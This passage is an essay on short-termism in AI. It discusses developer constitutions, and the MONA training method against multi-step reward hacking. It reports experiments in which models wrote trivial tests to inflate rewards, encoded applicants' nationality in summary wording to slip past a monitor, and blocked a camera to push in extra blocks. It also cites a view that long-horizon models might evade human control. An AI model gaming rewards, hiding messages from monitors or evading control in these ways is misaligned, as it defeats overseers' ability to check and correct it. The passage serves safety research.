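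A similar rule against reversals would detect a person who plans to wait for $60 and then takes $50. But it would show only that the two choices conflict, and someone would still have to decide which was the mistake. It would also miss steep discounting at a constant rate, which causes no reversals.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would leave this decision to the user. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. To avoid paternalism, they distinguish "consented guidance," in which people authorise a system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition." The walker could ask an assistant in the morning to suggest routes that avoid doughnut shops, and other users could choose an assistant that simply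 follows instructions.

This answer is appealing for people who know their weaknesses, as the sophisticated walker does. People who don't notice that they neglect the future are unlikely to ask for help with it. The answer also favours the preferences people have when they set up the assistant over their later ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that people have preferences at several time horizons and that it is unclear which should have authority. It also argues that interaction with AI helps to create preferences. A system could therefore obtain consent by changing what people want, and a measure of satisfied preferences wouldn't detect it. Laukkonen and colleagues present a research agenda and don't claim a full solution.

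### Principles that developers write down

AI companies have started to write down the values they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its model to have and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness*, the constitution tells Claude to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests." Anthropic has therefore instructed its model to look past revealed preferences. OpenAI publishes its own guidelines, the Model Spec. Laukkonen and colleagues think that such documents could encode virtues as well as prohibitions, although developers have so far used them mostly for safety limits.

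Whether the models comply is much less clear. In the constitution's preface, reproduced in the blog post *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026*, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals." The company promises to be open about the gaps, for instance in the system cards it publishes with its models. Smart and colleagues write that no independent party has evaluated Anthropic's approach, although the European Parliament relied on the company's claims about it when choosing Claude to provide access to its archives.

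Sharma and colleagues found that an Anthropic reward model did little to discourage disempowering answers, but their study began before Anthropic published the constitution, so it tests the general approach and not the constitution itself. A direct test would give a model requests in which the user's immediate wish conflicts with a long-term interest, and have judges who know how each case turned out score the advice. Comparing versions trained with and without the constitution's passage about flourishing would show whether the passage makes a difference. The versions would have to differ in their training, because instructions added to a prompt had weak or erratic effects on patience in earlier tests.

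Here the company decides which preferences are better. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* asks how and when Anthropic will amend the document, since a company under commercial pressure could weaken its principles as easily as it wrote them. The constitution also lists several Claude models among its contributors. If those models had absorbed human shortsightedness from their training, they could have introduced some of it into the standard meant to correct it, although the human lead authors could have caught the errors.

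Some people object to the long-term aim itself. A comment on the forum post *Claude's new constitution* reports the view that OpenAI's approach, which the commenter describes as making models obey orders, is safer than Anthropic's. A model with long-term goals might conclude that it should evade human control for the greater good, whereas one that only follows its current instructions has less reason to.

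### Deliberately short horizons

Safety researchers at Google DeepMind have developed a way to make training shortsighted on purpose. Reinforcement learning normally teaches an agent to value an action for everything that follows from it. If r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one and γ the discount factor, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

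r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Such an agent can learn to use its early steps to make later rewards easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They worry that capable agents will find versions of it that no human recognises as cheating. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops every reward after the first, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. In place of the missing rewards it adds an overseer's judgment, a₁, of how much the step will help later on:

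r₁ + a₁

The overseer judges whether each step looks useful without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans in which each step looks useful to the overseer.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and another for code that passed them. The table uses invented scores, with γ set to 1, to show the incentive to write easy tests.

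| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Value of the first step in ordinary training | Value of the first step under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the second reward larger, but under MONA the model gains nothing from them. As this reasoning predicts, models given ordinary training wrote trivial tests and poor code, and earned high rewards for both. The MONA models earned less reward during training but wrote better code, according to separate tests that the models couldn't influence. The difference appeared across ten runs of each method. To leave room for improvement, however, Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a bad programmer, so the starting point was artificial.

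In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its wording, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

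The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce coded messages between steps, but it is doubtful that the monitor's penalty caused them. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned a reward for pushing blocks into a hole. A camera ended the game after one block went in. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to obstruct the camera and push in both blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do well, and at some intermediate horizons it still did well without cheating.

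MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because flattery is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it can still gain by making the overseer think that an action will turn out well. A model could also pursue long-term plans because of habits it acquired elsewhere in training. And the method gives up good strategies that humans wouldn't recognise, such as an AlphaGo move that top Go players thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. For these reasons the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they considered weak and mostly low-stakes. That judgment may not hold for later systems.

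How the overseer forms an opinion affects what the agent learns. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on how a fixed copy of the model completed the decision, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. Kazeev and Phan instead recommend that developers reward outcomes rather than approval, and Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings also depend on outcomes.

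The disagreement arises partly because each side considers a different kind of system. A shop assistant that only gives advice has few ways to manipulate the result, so evaluators who learn the outcome mainly catch its lies. An agent that acts on a computer for hours has many ways to do so, and may have faked a good outcome. Developers could reward advice based on its results and long sequences of actions based on an overseer's prediction of their effects, but assistants increasingly both advise and act.

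Under MONA, the overseer decides what counts as better and supplies nearly all of the deliberate foresight in training. If the overseer gives little weight to a pipe that would burst in eight years, an agent that manages a town's maintenance will learn to postpone the repair. The agent would inherit this short-termism directly from the overseer, even if its pretraining text were full of prudent advice.

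Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could consult a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on future events. Better forecasts should help an overseer who cares about the eighth year but can't foresee it. But they also weaken the safeguard, because traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and bet that the agent will score well, and the overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why. The researchers' safest option is for overseers to approve only steps that would help them complete the task themselves, which limits an agent's planning to what its overseer can foresee.
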